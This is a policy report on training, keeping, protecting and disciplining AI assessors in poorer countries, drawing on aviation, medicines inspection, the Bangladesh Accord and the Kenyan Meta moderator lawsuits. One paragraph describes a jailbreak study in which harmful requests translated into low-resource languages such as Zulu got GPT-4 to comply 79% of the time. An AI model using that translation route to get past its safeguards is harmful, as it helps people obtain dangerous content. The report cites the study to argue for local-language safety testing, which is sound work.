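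Regional bodies with permanent staff could do more of this work if their members paid for them. *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025) estimates that a basic regional aviation safety body needs $3.94 million a year, enough for two experts in each discipline. The body that serves Nigeria, Ghana and some of their neighbours had $1.2 million. The one for southern Africa had only one expert in most disciplines, so one resignation could stop part of its work. Many governments paid their contributions late or not in full.

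Ministers have also been reluctant to tax passengers instead. The West African body's members agreed to introduce a levy in 2012 but never did, and southern African ministers rejected one because flying was already expensive. Konzali and colleagues calculate that $0.42 per international passenger would raise about $3.4 million a year for the West African body, nearly three times its budget. They want an organisation independent of member governments to collect it. For AI, the equivalent might be a small charge on each high-risk system sold in the region, which sellers would pay directly to the shared body.

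PASO, the Pacific islands' shared aviation office, shows how long such a body takes to build. The Asian Development Bank's *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)* found that the office depended on experienced staff from richer countries and that regional expertise would take many years to develop. The bank also judged the office's early management weak. A reform funded by the World Bank took another eight years and ended in 2022. PASO, which is not a neutral judge, calls the reform an outstanding success.

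The best model for AI assessment is probably the joint factory inspections in East Africa. The countries there need one another because some have very few inspectors. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* (Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues, 2025) reports 92 in mainland Tanzania, three in South Sudan and two in Burundi. Each joint team has two inspectors from stronger regulators and one from a weaker regulator, who learns by doing a real inspection. Between 2016 and 2022 the scheme covered 37 factories, of which 24 met the standard. The physical inspections took a median of three days, but scheduling them took a median of 57 days in 2018, against a target of 14.

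An AI team could work the same way, and much of the team could work remotely. The trainee should do part of the testing herself and sign for that part. If she only watches, her name may be on the report, but her country won't have gained a trained assessor.

### Recognising each other's qualifications

The Washington Accord is the best-known agreement on engineering qualifications. Professional bodies from six English-speaking countries signed it in 1989. Each member accredits engineering degrees in its own country and treats degrees accredited by the other members as equivalent. The members regularly review one another's accreditation methods. The accord now has more than 20 members, including bodies from India, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa.

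The Accord covers degrees but not licences, so an Indian graduate who moves to Texas still has to meet the state's other licensing requirements. It also mostly helps countries that already have strong accreditors. South Africa joined in 1999 and was the only full African member for more than two decades. In India, recognition extends only to accredited programmes at certain institutions. A similar accord for AI assessors would be premature while nobody agrees on what an assessor should know, but a few neighbouring countries could start by accepting one another's practical examinations.

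Recognition has an awkward side effect, because a certificate that employers accept abroad makes it easier for its holder to leave.

Countries can also share an accreditation body, which checks certifiers and laboratories. West Africa's shared body serves eight countries and gained international recognition in May 2022, according to UNIDO's *International recognition of the West African Accreditation System*. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, had proposed the body. Mutisya (2025), in *Mutual Recognition Arrangements*, writes that only 14 of Africa's 54 countries have a national accreditation body, but that count includes the shared bodies for West and southern Africa, so more than 14 countries are covered. The African Accreditation Cooperation (AFRAC) has also run a mutual recognition arrangement since 2018. Accreditation bodies assess one another, and those that pass agree to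 accept results from laboratories and certifiers the others have accredited.

On 1 January 2026, the two global accreditation networks merged. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". ILAC, one of the merged networks, says AFRAC and the other regional groups will continue to support the assessments. A small country therefore has little reason to build its own accreditor for AI. However, accreditation can't supply the missing assessors, and it helps an exporter only if the foreign regulator accepts the results.

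### What already exists for AI

India is the furthest ahead of the countries discussed here. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had 231 audit firms on its approved list in January 2026, according to PIB, the government's press office. CERT-In's audit guidelines cover AI systems and stress auditors' independence, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines*. India could therefore adapt this list instead of starting a new one.

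The length of the list shows how many firms can sell audits, but not how many faults they find. A firm that is good at finding stolen passwords may not notice that a Hindi chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The Gujarat trial suggests that official approval also can't keep auditors honest when their clients choose them. A smaller country could publish a similar list cheaply but might have only three firms to list.

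India also announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, built around a network of universities and other partners. Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 with no Latin American members. The ILINA Program in Nairobi runs research fellowships in AI safety, and AI Safety South Africa runs courses. Both train people who could become assessors, but neither replaces a professional examination.

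In Latin America, AI rules are developing faster than the workforce of assessors. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, and Peru adopted detailed rules under its AI law in September 2025. Neither country appears to have a profession of AI assessors who have qualified by exam and are ready to check compliance.

Language is the strongest reason to train local people. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but when members of the international network tested two models in ten languages in 2025, including Kiswahili and Telugu, they still found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English.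 A foreign assessor can have test questions translated, but she may not recognise a local insult, a regional name for a drug or a threat phrased as a proverb.

This suggests the following division of work:

| Work | Best approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Borrow | Few teams have the access or equipment |
| Examining assessors and accrediting certifiers | Share | One country has too few candidates |
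| Assessing complex systems used in several countries | Share | Mixed teams save money and train newcomers |
| Testing in local languages | Build | Foreign reports are weakest here |
| Checking how a local hospital or bank uses a system | Build | Someone has to return and see whether it fixed the problem |
| Deciding whether to allow a system | Build | The government remains responsible even if others do the testing |

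### The price of an examination

A certificate that seems cheap in California can be unaffordable in Nairobi. The IEEE's AI ethics certificate, for example, costs a non-member $1,448 with self-study.

| Country | Economic output per person, 2024 (approximate) | Certificate as a share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 1.7% |
| Brazil | $10,300 | 14% |
| India | $2,700 | 54% |
| Kenya | $2,200 | 66% |

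Output per person is only a rough guide, since technical workers earn well above the average in all four countries. But even an engineer on $1,000 a month would spend about six weeks' pay, compared with about four days' pay for one on $10,000 a month.

Certifiers could charge less in poorer countries, as some regulators in other fields already do. Tanzania charges $4,000 to inspect a factory in East Africa and $7,000 to inspect one in America. Offering an online examination to one more candidate costs little, but a practical test needs computing power and someone to mark it. A regional body could buy places for candidates in bulk or run the practical test itself.

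Employers should usually pay. If candidates have to pay, the profession will consist mainly of people from wealthy families and people who plan to recover the cost by working abroad.

### Keeping the people a country has trained

Training numbers can be misleading because trained staff may leave. WHO reports that at least 673 staff of African medicines regulators received support between 2018 and 2024, but not how many are still in their jobs. Aviation authorities have long had trouble keeping inspectors. More than a decade ago, the Flight Safety Foundation quoted an ICAO paper that described many vacancies and trained inspectors leaving for other authorities or private companies. AI assessors can leave even more easily because foreign companies can hire them to work remotely.

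Suppose a country trains 40 assessors and loses a quarter of them each year. After three years it has

40 × 0.75³ ≈ 17.

A country that loses a quarter of its assessors each year must train 10 new ones annually to keep 40. Only about 17 of the 40 will have at least three years' experience, and they would lead assessments and supervise the others.

Now suppose that an extra $6,000 a year for each assessor cuts the annual loss to 10%. About 29 of the original 40 remain after three years, and the country needs only four replacements a year. The extra pay costs $240,000 a year and saves the training of six people. On that basis alone, it is worthwhile only if replacing an assessor costs more than

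$240,000 / 6 = $40,000.

The course and the examination will probably cost less than that. The salary of a beginner who can't yet work alone, plus her supervisor's time, might bring the total close to $40,000. The stronger argument for the extra pay is that 29 of the 40 assessors, rather than 17, would be experienced. A government that can't afford to pay everyone more should start with the lead assessors.

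Return-of-service terms cost less. The country pays for the training, and the assessor agrees to work there for three years or repay part of the cost. If this cuts the annual loss to 5%, 34 assessors remain at the end of the term. If half of them leave as soon as it ends, the country is back to 17.

| Policy | Yearly loss | Left after three years | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 25% | 17 | Losses continue |
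| Extra pay | 10% | 29 | Losses stay low while the money lasts |
| Three-year service terms | 5% | 34 | Many may leave together |

Training 13 or 14 people a year would be better than training 40 at once, because their terms wouldn't all end together. Combining the two policies would also help, with service terms for beginners and extra pay for those who stay on.

Service terms can make an assessor easier to intimidate, because dismissal could leave her in debt as well as out of work. The contract should cancel the debt if her employer dismisses her without proving misconduct, or if she resigns after a documented safety refusal.

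Some departures do little harm. An assessor who moves from the regulator to a local hospital may catch more faults there. One who takes a job abroad could stay on a reserve list and give second opinions remotely if she has no conflict of interest. The regulator should therefore count the former assessors it can still call on as well as those it employs.

### Foreign certificates and local ones

A country that accepts only foreign certificates may shut out the people it most needs. ISACA's entry rule, for example, would exclude a nurse who speaks three local languages and has spent two years finding errors in medical chatbots but has no audit or accounting credential. Foreign examinations also tend to test foreign law, and candidates who think clearly in Portuguese or Bengali may lose marks for their English.

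Local assessors can lose work if foreign buyers don't trust their certificate. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to sell an AI product in Europe, and its customers have never heard of the certificate its Kenyan assessor holds. The company will have to hire a European assessor as well, and may soon stop hiring the Kenyan one. Foreign buyers may be prejudiced, but they may also have good reason to be careful, because officials under pressure to announce a large number of assessors could easily lower the pass mark.

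For systems used domestically, excluding local experts is the greater danger, because foreign assessors will probably miss some faults that a local assessor would notice. Lack of trust matters more for exports, since even an excellent assessment does little good if the buyer ignores it.

A country can reduce both risks by splitting the examination. Brundage and colleagues propose a common foundation with specialist endorsements, which would suit this well. Candidates could meet the foundation requirement with a foreign certificate or an equivalent regional examination in their own language. Everyone who assesses local systems, including foreigners, would then take a practical test on local languages and law. Examiners from another country would mark a sample of the papers, and the certifier would publish the pass rate.

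### What makes a corps last

Five conditions matter most, roughly in this order:

1. **An income that ministers can't easily withhold.** Africa's regional aviation bodies have treaties, mandates and expert staff, but unpaid contributions still stop their work. Donors are useful for buying equipment and starting courses. Fees or a levy should pay the salaries.
2. **Regular work with consequences.** Assessors lose their skills if they have nothing to assess, and good ones leave if nobody acts on their findings. A government can create work without a new AI law by requiring an assessment before a ministry or public hospital buys a high-risk system.
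3. **Enough experienced people who stay.** The regulator should be able to lose its best assessor without having to stop any type of assessment, which means at least two people in each essential specialism.
4. **Neighbours who accept shared findings.** Without a deadline for national decisions, a regional assessment becomes one more step before the national one.
5. **Recognition abroad.** This comes last because it mainly helps exporters and can speed up emigration. It becomes much more valuable once the first three conditions keep people at home.

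The order would change for a country with a large software export industry, which might need recognition abroad almost immediately. A very small country might start by working with its neighbours, since it may never have enough work to keep even two assessors busy.

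## Protecting refusal where jobs are scarce and courts are slow

Even a country that trains good assessors and keeps them at home will get false approvals if an assessor who refuses can't pay her rent. The draft refusal right offers double back pay to an assessor who wins her case. That may worry a developer, but it does little for an assessor who has two months' savings and must wait four years for a ruling.

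Suppose an assessor in Nairobi earns $414 a month, the wage that some Facebook content moderators there received according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Her employer dismisses her for refusing, and four years later a court awards her twice her lost pay:

2 × 48 × $414 = $39,744.

Where courts are slow, paying her quickly matters more than paying her a lot. If she has an even chance of winning, the claim is worth about $19,900 on average, but she would wait four years for the money and has to borrow at 5% a month to live until then. A dollar paid in four years is worth about 10 cents to her today, so the claim is worth about $1,900. At the same rate, six months of ordinary wages, starting next month, would be worth $2,100 to her, although they add up to only an eighth of the $19,900.

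An employer may not need to dismiss an assessor who refuses. Many data labellers, who prepare and check the material that AI systems learn from, have so little job security that WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) counts three- and six-month contracts at one Kenyan employer as progress. An assessor on a three-month contract who refuses in the second month may not get another one, so a refusal law should treat non-renewal as possible retaliation. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in July 2026 that employers can't use repeated short contracts to deny workers permanent rights, as Kamau (2026) reported in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*. The ruling should help people whose contracts have been renewed for years, but probably not someone in her first few months.

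### What clothing brands signed after Rana Plaza

The best-documented attempt to solve this problem comes from garment factories. In April 2013, cracks appeared in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several of them. The next morning, workers who had seen the cracks tried to refuse to go in, but managers threatened them with the loss of a month's pay, according to a statement carried by EU Reporter. The workers went in, and the building collapsed that day, killing about 1,100 people.

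Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It involved about 200 brands and unions and covered almost 1,700 factories, according to Reuters' *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit a high in 2018*. The Accord was a binding contract, unlike the codes of conduct brands had relied on before. Each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections and make repairs, stop buying from those that refused, and help make the repairs affordable. If a factory closed for repairs, the brand had to make the supplier keep paying its workers for up to six months. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and enforce the result in the brand's home country.

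A chief inspector independent of the brands, unions and factories led a team of engineers, and the Accord published their findings for each factory. By October 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, about 72 per factory. Factory owners missed many repair deadlines, but by 2019 they had fixed about 90% of the hazards from the first inspections.

The Accord also gave workers the right to stay out of a building they reasonably believed to be unsafe, without losing pay. A worker could complain in confidence to the Accord's staff, who could send an engineer. If the engineer confirmed the danger, the factory had to deal with it or lose its foreign customers, so the worker didn't need to sue.

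Workers filed 662 safety complaints in 2018, more than in the previous four years combined (490). Unions saw the increase as a sign that the system worked. Growing trust seems a better explanation than growing danger, because the factories had repaired most of the known hazards by then.

The International Labor Rights Forum's *Calling for Remedy* found that the Accord's complaints system protected workers from retaliation and let them refuse dangerous work. The report drew on complaint records and on interviews from October 2018, and included two factory case studies. The Forum had signed the Accord as a witness and wanted it to continue, so the report is better evidence that the system could protect a worker than of how often it did.

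Brands paid for the inspectors and the complaints staff through annual fees of up to $500,000, which rose with the amount they bought in Bangladesh. Factory owners paid for most of the repairs and resented it, especially when brands kept pushing for lower prices. In 2016 two global unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both cases settled within about a year and a half, and one brand paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

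In 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory that the Accord covered, killing 13 people. Engineers had not checked the boiler because boilers were outside the Accord's scope.

The government and many factory owners disliked the foreign-run inspectorate. After a long dispute in the Bangladeshi courts, the Accord handed its local staff and work to a national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on its board. Critics objected that owners would help oversee inspections of their own factories, and that the unions' share had fallen from half. The brands' duties stayed binding through a separate agreement, which became the International Accord in 2021.

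The council still runs the complaints system and began accepting non-safety complaints in November 2025, according to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025). After an earthquake, the council's engineers inspected factories with reported cracks or injuries, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. So the inspections and the complaints system have outlasted the founding agreement, and brands still help pay for them. It is harder to tell whether the council is as strict as its predecessor, because these reports come from an organisation involved in the system.

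### The Facebook moderators in Nairobi

Content moderators in Kenya had to rely on the courts. Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that worked for Meta. He says Sama dismissed him in 2019 for organising his colleagues. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* reports that Motaung sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Both companies have defended their employment practices.

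In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation centre that Sama ran, eliminating more than 200 jobs. More than 180 moderators sued that March. They alleged that the dismissals were unfair and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a report that the migrants among them could have to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs, and so lose access to justice.

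The moderators won quick protection at first. Foxglove (2023), a British nonprofit that supports the cases, announced that in June 2023 a judge had called Meta their true employer, partly because they had used its software, and had ordered that they keep their jobs and pay until the full hearing. The judge also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. But dozens of moderators did not receive the pay, and in December, after mediation had failed, a judge ruled that Meta was not in contempt of court, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023).

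In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both lawsuits could proceed in Kenya, but it also lifted the order protecting the moderators' jobs. Muthoni (2024) explains in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* that the lower court had issued the order with no end date and before hearing the companies' side. A more modest temporary order for assessors, granting 60 days' pay and giving the employer a hearing in the first week, would be more likely to survive an appeal.

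Meta then asked for a pause while it went to the Supreme Court, but a judge refused, according to Mwananchi. Rulings due in February 2026 were delayed again, and Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) describes the moderators' frustration. In April the court cleared the way for a full hearing and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

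No court appears to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026, more than four and a half years after Motaung sued. A court could still find for Meta and Sama. Other former moderators have also sued, including 30 who are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Meanwhile, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported in April that Sama planned the layoffs after trying and failing to keep Meta's business. Weeks earlier, press reports had said that some workers in Kenya had to view intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Nobody has shown that the reports led Meta to leave, but a worker who saw this might well hesitate to complain about the next client. In November the Oversight Lab, a rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter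 rules on outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

### Which of these workers assess AI

Most of the moderators judged what people had posted, so they were not AI assessors. Data labelling is more mixed. One worker WageIndicator interviewed had tagged photos and also written prompts for the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Whether someone counts as an AI assessor therefore depends more on the task than on the job title.

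| Task | Is it AI assessment? | What the worker might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a post breaks Facebook's rules | No | More graphic material than she can safely view |
| Tagging people and cars in video | No | Footage that invades someone's privacy |
| Labelling violent text to train a safety filter | No, though her mistakes can weaken the filter | Labels that she knows are wrong |
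| Rating a chatbot's answers | Yes, if the ratings measure its safety | Marking answers as safe without time to read them |
| Trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice | Yes | Leaving successful attacks out of the results |
| Checking an automated moderator's decisions | Yes | Approving a sample that she never checked |

A refusal right for AI assessors would cover the workers in the last three rows. The other workers need protection too, but mainly through ordinary labour and health law. Neither Motaung's case nor the larger one depends on a refusal to approve an AI system, so a victory would not directly establish a right to refuse. It could still make foreign clients answerable for how their contractors treat assessors.

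Pay systems can penalize a refusal before any manager hears of it. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* cites testimony that moderators could lose money for missing their targets even when the material was complex and unclear. If a chatbot tester has to rate 400 answers a day and declines to rate 50 that she can't judge, her score falls automatically. Her contract should exclude those 50 from the calculation.

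Workers have begun to organise. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI voted to form a union. The Data Labelers Association has 1,100 members and says it met and trained about 30,000 workers in six months. It helped WageIndicator with a survey in which nine in ten respondents said they were worried about their future. None of the women and two in ten of the men earned enough to cover their estimated living and work costs. The survey had 57 voluntary respondents and took place during the layoffs, so the percentages may not hold for Kenyan labellers in general.

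### Who pays in year ten

Several kinds of support can reach a worker before a court rules. Many start with a grant, which leaves open who will pay for them after ten years.

| Support | What it can do in the first month | Who pays in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Union or workers' association | Send someone to the meeting with her manager, organise a joint refusal | Members, if they have steady work |
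| Legal defence fund | Pay a lawyer to write to the employer | Donors, or unions and professional bodies |
| Income fund | Replace her wages | Clients through a levy, or an endowment |
| PPLAAF | Advise her on law, security and the press | Donors |
| Anonymous expert advice | Tell her whether her concern is technically sound | Donors, or a professional body |
| Liability for the foreign client | Give the client a reason to settle quickly | The client, for as long as it buys the work |

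Member dues are the most natural source of permanent income for unions, but low wages limit how much they can raise. If each of the Data Labelers Association's 1,100 members paid $1 a month, the association would raise $13,200 a year. That would support 11 people for six months at $200 a month, roughly what the surveyed workers earned. Divided among the 1,108 people Sama laid off, it would have come to about $12 each. Such a fund can cover a few refusals but not the loss of a major client.

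A union also has to organise beyond one employer, because a client can replace a whole contractor. Kenyan law has become more helpful here. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

Lawyers matter even in slow courts. Motaung and the other moderators could hardly have fought Meta for years without their Kenyan lawyers and Foxglove. But someone has to keep funding a case like theirs, and a donor that expected two years of litigation may not want to pay for six.

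An income fund for AI assessors could be fairly cheap. Suppose a region has 500 outsourced assessors earning $1,000 a month, and employers dismiss five of them each year for refusing. Paying all five a year's wages would cost $60,000. Legal help at $10,000 each would add $50,000, and staff would add $90,000, for a total of $200,000 a year. If clients pay $12 million a year for the assessors' work, a levy of about 1.7% would cover it. Alternatively, a donor could make a one-time gift of $5 million, from which the fund could spend 4% a year.

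The fund should pay based on the written refusal notice, without waiting to find out who was right. Some people will abuse this, and the fund can stop paying anyone who plainly lied. But it shouldn't ask an honest assessor to return the money if a reviewer later disagrees with her, or she will worry about having to repay it when she decides whether to refuse.

The Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa (PPLAAF) has given free legal and practical help since 2017, funded by donors. It supported Gradi Koko and Navy Malela, two bank auditors from the Democratic Republic of Congo who exposed suspicious transactions. A Congolese court sentenced them to death in their absence after they had fled to Europe. Few AI assessors will face anything like that, but one who checks a government's surveillance system might need a safe place to go as well as a lawyer. PPLAAF mostly helps people who disclose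 wrongdoing, so an assessor who only refuses to sign may not qualify.

Anonymous advice costs much less. AIWI, the nonprofit that Koch runs, lets people inside AI companies ask independent experts questions anonymously. An assessor could learn that her worry has an innocent explanation, or get support for a claim that her belief was reasonable. The advice is less useful to a labeller who sees only a small part of a system, and a very specific question may still identify the person asking. A professional body could eventually fund the service from members' fees.

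Making the foreign client liable is the most powerful option because the client has the money and controls the contract, but the worker first has to know who the client is. A moderators' union and the nonprofit Personaldata.io mapped data work flowing from 39 African countries through subcontractors to companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Personaldata.io's director told the news site Rest of World that subcontractors can profit from hiring where governments enforce rights less strictly.

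The serious objection to liability is that clients will leave. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm. Meta may have had other reasons for leaving, but a poor country that imposes liability when its neighbours do not risks losing work to them.

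The Accord reduced this risk by binding the buyers, so a brand couldn't escape its duties by switching to another Bangladeshi factory. It would be harder to copy for labelling work, which is easier to move abroad than a garment industry. Assessors of local-language systems are in a stronger position than photo taggers, because a developer that needs a chatbot tested in Kiswahili can't easily send the job to Manila.

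A contract can also make it more expensive for a client to leave. If Meta had owed each of the 1,108 workers six months' pay, at $200 to $414 a month, the total would have been $1.3 million to $2.8 million. Meta could easily have afforded that, and the workers would have had time to find other jobs.

### A minimum package

A developer or public body that buys assessment work in a lower-resource setting could put these terms into its contracts now. The buyer should not be able to cancel those terms while a refusal is in dispute.

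| Term | Who pays in year ten | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker knows the client's name and can complain directly to an independent body, which replies within five working days | Clients, through fees | Evidence from Bangladesh for the independent body; judgement for the deadline |
| The independent body publishes each complaint and its outcome without naming the worker | Clients, through fees | Practice in Bangladesh, though nobody has separated its effect from the rest of the Accord |
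| The client shares liability for retaliation and accepts binding arbitration in its home country | The client | Evidence from the Accord's two settlements; Kenya shows how slow the alternative can be |
| Wages continue for up to a year after a dismissal for refusing, starting within 14 days | A levy of about 2%, or an endowment | Judgement about the amount; Kenya shows why the money shouldn't depend on the employer |
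| A refused task doesn't lower the worker's score, and non-renewal counts as possible retaliation | The employer | Judgement, based on testimony about pay penalties and short contracts |
| The worker can bring a union representative and get free legal and technical advice | Members' dues, topped up by the levy | Some evidence that organised support keeps cases alive; judgement that it would help with AI refusals |
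| A client that leaves during a dispute owes six months' wages | The client | Judgement |

The independent body and the wage fund should come first. The Accord is good evidence that client-funded inspectors can act on a worker's warning without waiting for a court, but it combined many measures and had no comparison group. It also followed a disaster that made refusing to sign embarrassing for brands. AI developers have had no equivalent shock, so the first buyers to accept these terms will probably be governments and development banks, which can write them into their purchasing rules.

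## Disciplining assessors and testing whether the scheme works

Refusal rights and wage funds protect assessors who object to a release, but do nothing about those who approve too easily. Some people who sign AI audits will be careless or dishonest, and a certifying body has to find them. Whoever pays for the scheme will also want to know whether it catches unsafe systems.

### From complaint to penalty

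A certifying body should inspect a sample of finished audits every year as well as acting on complaints. Complaints are an inexpensive way to find bad work, but a client rarely complains about an audit it passed, and the people harmed may never learn that there was an audit. California's agency can remove an auditor from its register, but it mostly acts on complaints.

Inspectors would review the auditor's working papers: her test plans, logs, interview notes and drafts. If she reports that a monitor caught 97% of harmful actions, the inspector would look for the test runs behind the figure, count them, and check whether she left any out.

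Genuine records can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a service that repeatedly recorded public web pages. The content of 298 pages changed between visits, but 294 of them stayed exactly the same size, so a check of file sizes alone would have missed nearly every change. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it excluded. An inspector could treat the absence of any of these details as a fault in itself.

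For a first, minor fault, the body might require a correction and a follow-up inspection. It could limit a weak auditor to supervised work, suspend one who may do further harm, and withdraw the certificate of one who knowingly signed a false report. It should be slow to suspend anyone solely on a developer's complaint, because a developer could easily use one to punish an assessor who had just refused to sign. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, has added ways to resolve cases without the full process (FRC, 2026).

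American financial auditors have generous rights of appeal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of US-listed companies. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft inspection report, and can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version. These appeals sometimes succeed. For example, the PCAOB (2026) announced that it had updated a report because of an SEC decision. But the process is confidential, so the public usually can't tell whether a finding was changed because it was wrong or because the firm was influential. A body for AI auditors should publish how many findings it changed on appeal, and why.

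The PCAOB handles the public record better. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. It expanded two reports for this reason in September (PCAOB, 2026). A public register of individual AI assessors could list suspensions and the reasons for them, but leave out unproven complaints.

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Developers would find this body harder to influence than a trade association, but a government that approves the standards can also weaken them.

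### How much a careless signature should cost

A certifying body can take away an assessor's certificate, but anyone she harmed has to seek compensation under liability law. An assessor is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonably competent assessor would. Gross negligence is a far worse lapse, such as signing off without opening the test logs.

If liability is too low, carelessness pays. Suppose a firm can save $300,000 by skipping the hardest tests, and that skipping them creates a 2% chance that it will miss a harmful fault and lose a negligence case. If L is the most a court can make it pay, skipping the tests loses money only when

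0.02 × L > $300,000, or L > $15 million.

With a $5 million cap, the careless firm would be $200,000 better off on average. If victims had to prove gross negligence and could do so in only a quarter of these cases, L would have to exceed $60 million.

Unlimited liability can deter careful firms too, because courts make mistakes. Suppose a careful firm has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blamed for a $2 billion disaster. Its expected loss is $2 million, twice the fee for a $1 million audit. A sensible firm would turn down the work, or fill its report with so many disclaimers that nobody could rely on it. The firms most willing to sign might be those with too little money to be worth suing.

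Financial audit has long faced the same problem. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable to a lender that wasn't their client for ordinary negligence, because it feared that such claims would have no limit. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main danger |
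|---|---|---|
| Liability for ordinary negligence, no cap | Victims can recover their full losses | Careful firms leave or disclaim everything |
| Liability only for gross negligence | More firms accept the work | Ordinary carelessness costs nothing |
| Ordinary negligence with a cap | Firms can estimate and insure the risk | A low cap makes carelessness profitable |
| Compulsory insurance | Victims get paid even if a small firm can't pay | A fully insured firm has less reason to be careful |
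| Safe harbour for researchers | People can test models without fear of a lawsuit | Too broad a version could protect careless approvals |

For audits that a law requires, the German combination of a liability cap and compulsory insurance up to that cap seems best. The cap should be well above what a firm can save by cutting corners. Insurers could charge careful firms lower premiums, but they have few past claims from AI audits on which to base prices. Deductibles would help only a little, since a small firm couldn't afford one anywhere near $15 million. Keeping insured firms careful will therefore depend heavily on inspections.

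A researcher who tests a chatbot without an invitation may break the company's terms of use, lose her account or face a legal threat. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people for good-faith safety research that follows rules on disclosing flaws.

Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours for research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, and only if the safe harbours avoid "a liability gap". Such a gap could arise if an auditor was immune and the developer escaped blame by pointing to her approval, leaving an injured customer with nobody to sue. The simplest way to avoid this is to limit the auditor's immunity to her testing, so that she remains liable for what she certifies. She shouldn't owe damages for trying to break into a model with good reason, but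 she should if she certifies that nobody could break in when she never tried.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

Financial auditors have detailed standards, licences and regular inspections. Even so, inspectors find a lot of poor work.

A "Part I.A" deficiency, the PCAOB's most serious category, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 13% of 312 audits at the six largest US firms in 2025. It counted only one case in which a company had to correct its published accounts.

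The figures by firm come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The British figures come from the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) and show the share of audits that needed more than limited improvements. The PCAOB and the FRC use different tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

| Firms | Audits in latest round | Share falling short, previous round | Share falling short, latest round |
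|---|---|---|---|
| US: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC | 256 | 20% | 8% |
| US: BDO | 29 | 60% | 34% |
| US: Grant Thornton | 27 | 48% | 33% |
| UK: six largest firms | 103 | 14% | 17% |
| UK: other firms | 13 | 62% | 54% |

Smaller firms often do worse. Across all the US firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). Both regulators choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates may not describe all audits. However, when the FRC added some lower-risk audits at the largest firms, it found no significant difference in quality.

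Of the 116 British audits, 21% fell short, the same share as the year before, but the number needing significant improvements dropped from ten to three. The most common serious problem was the auditor's failure to challenge a company's assumptions about whether its assets had lost value. Firms attributed such failures partly to auditors relying on the previous year's work and looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. AI auditors have fewer settled rules to follow, so they will have to rely even more on judgement.

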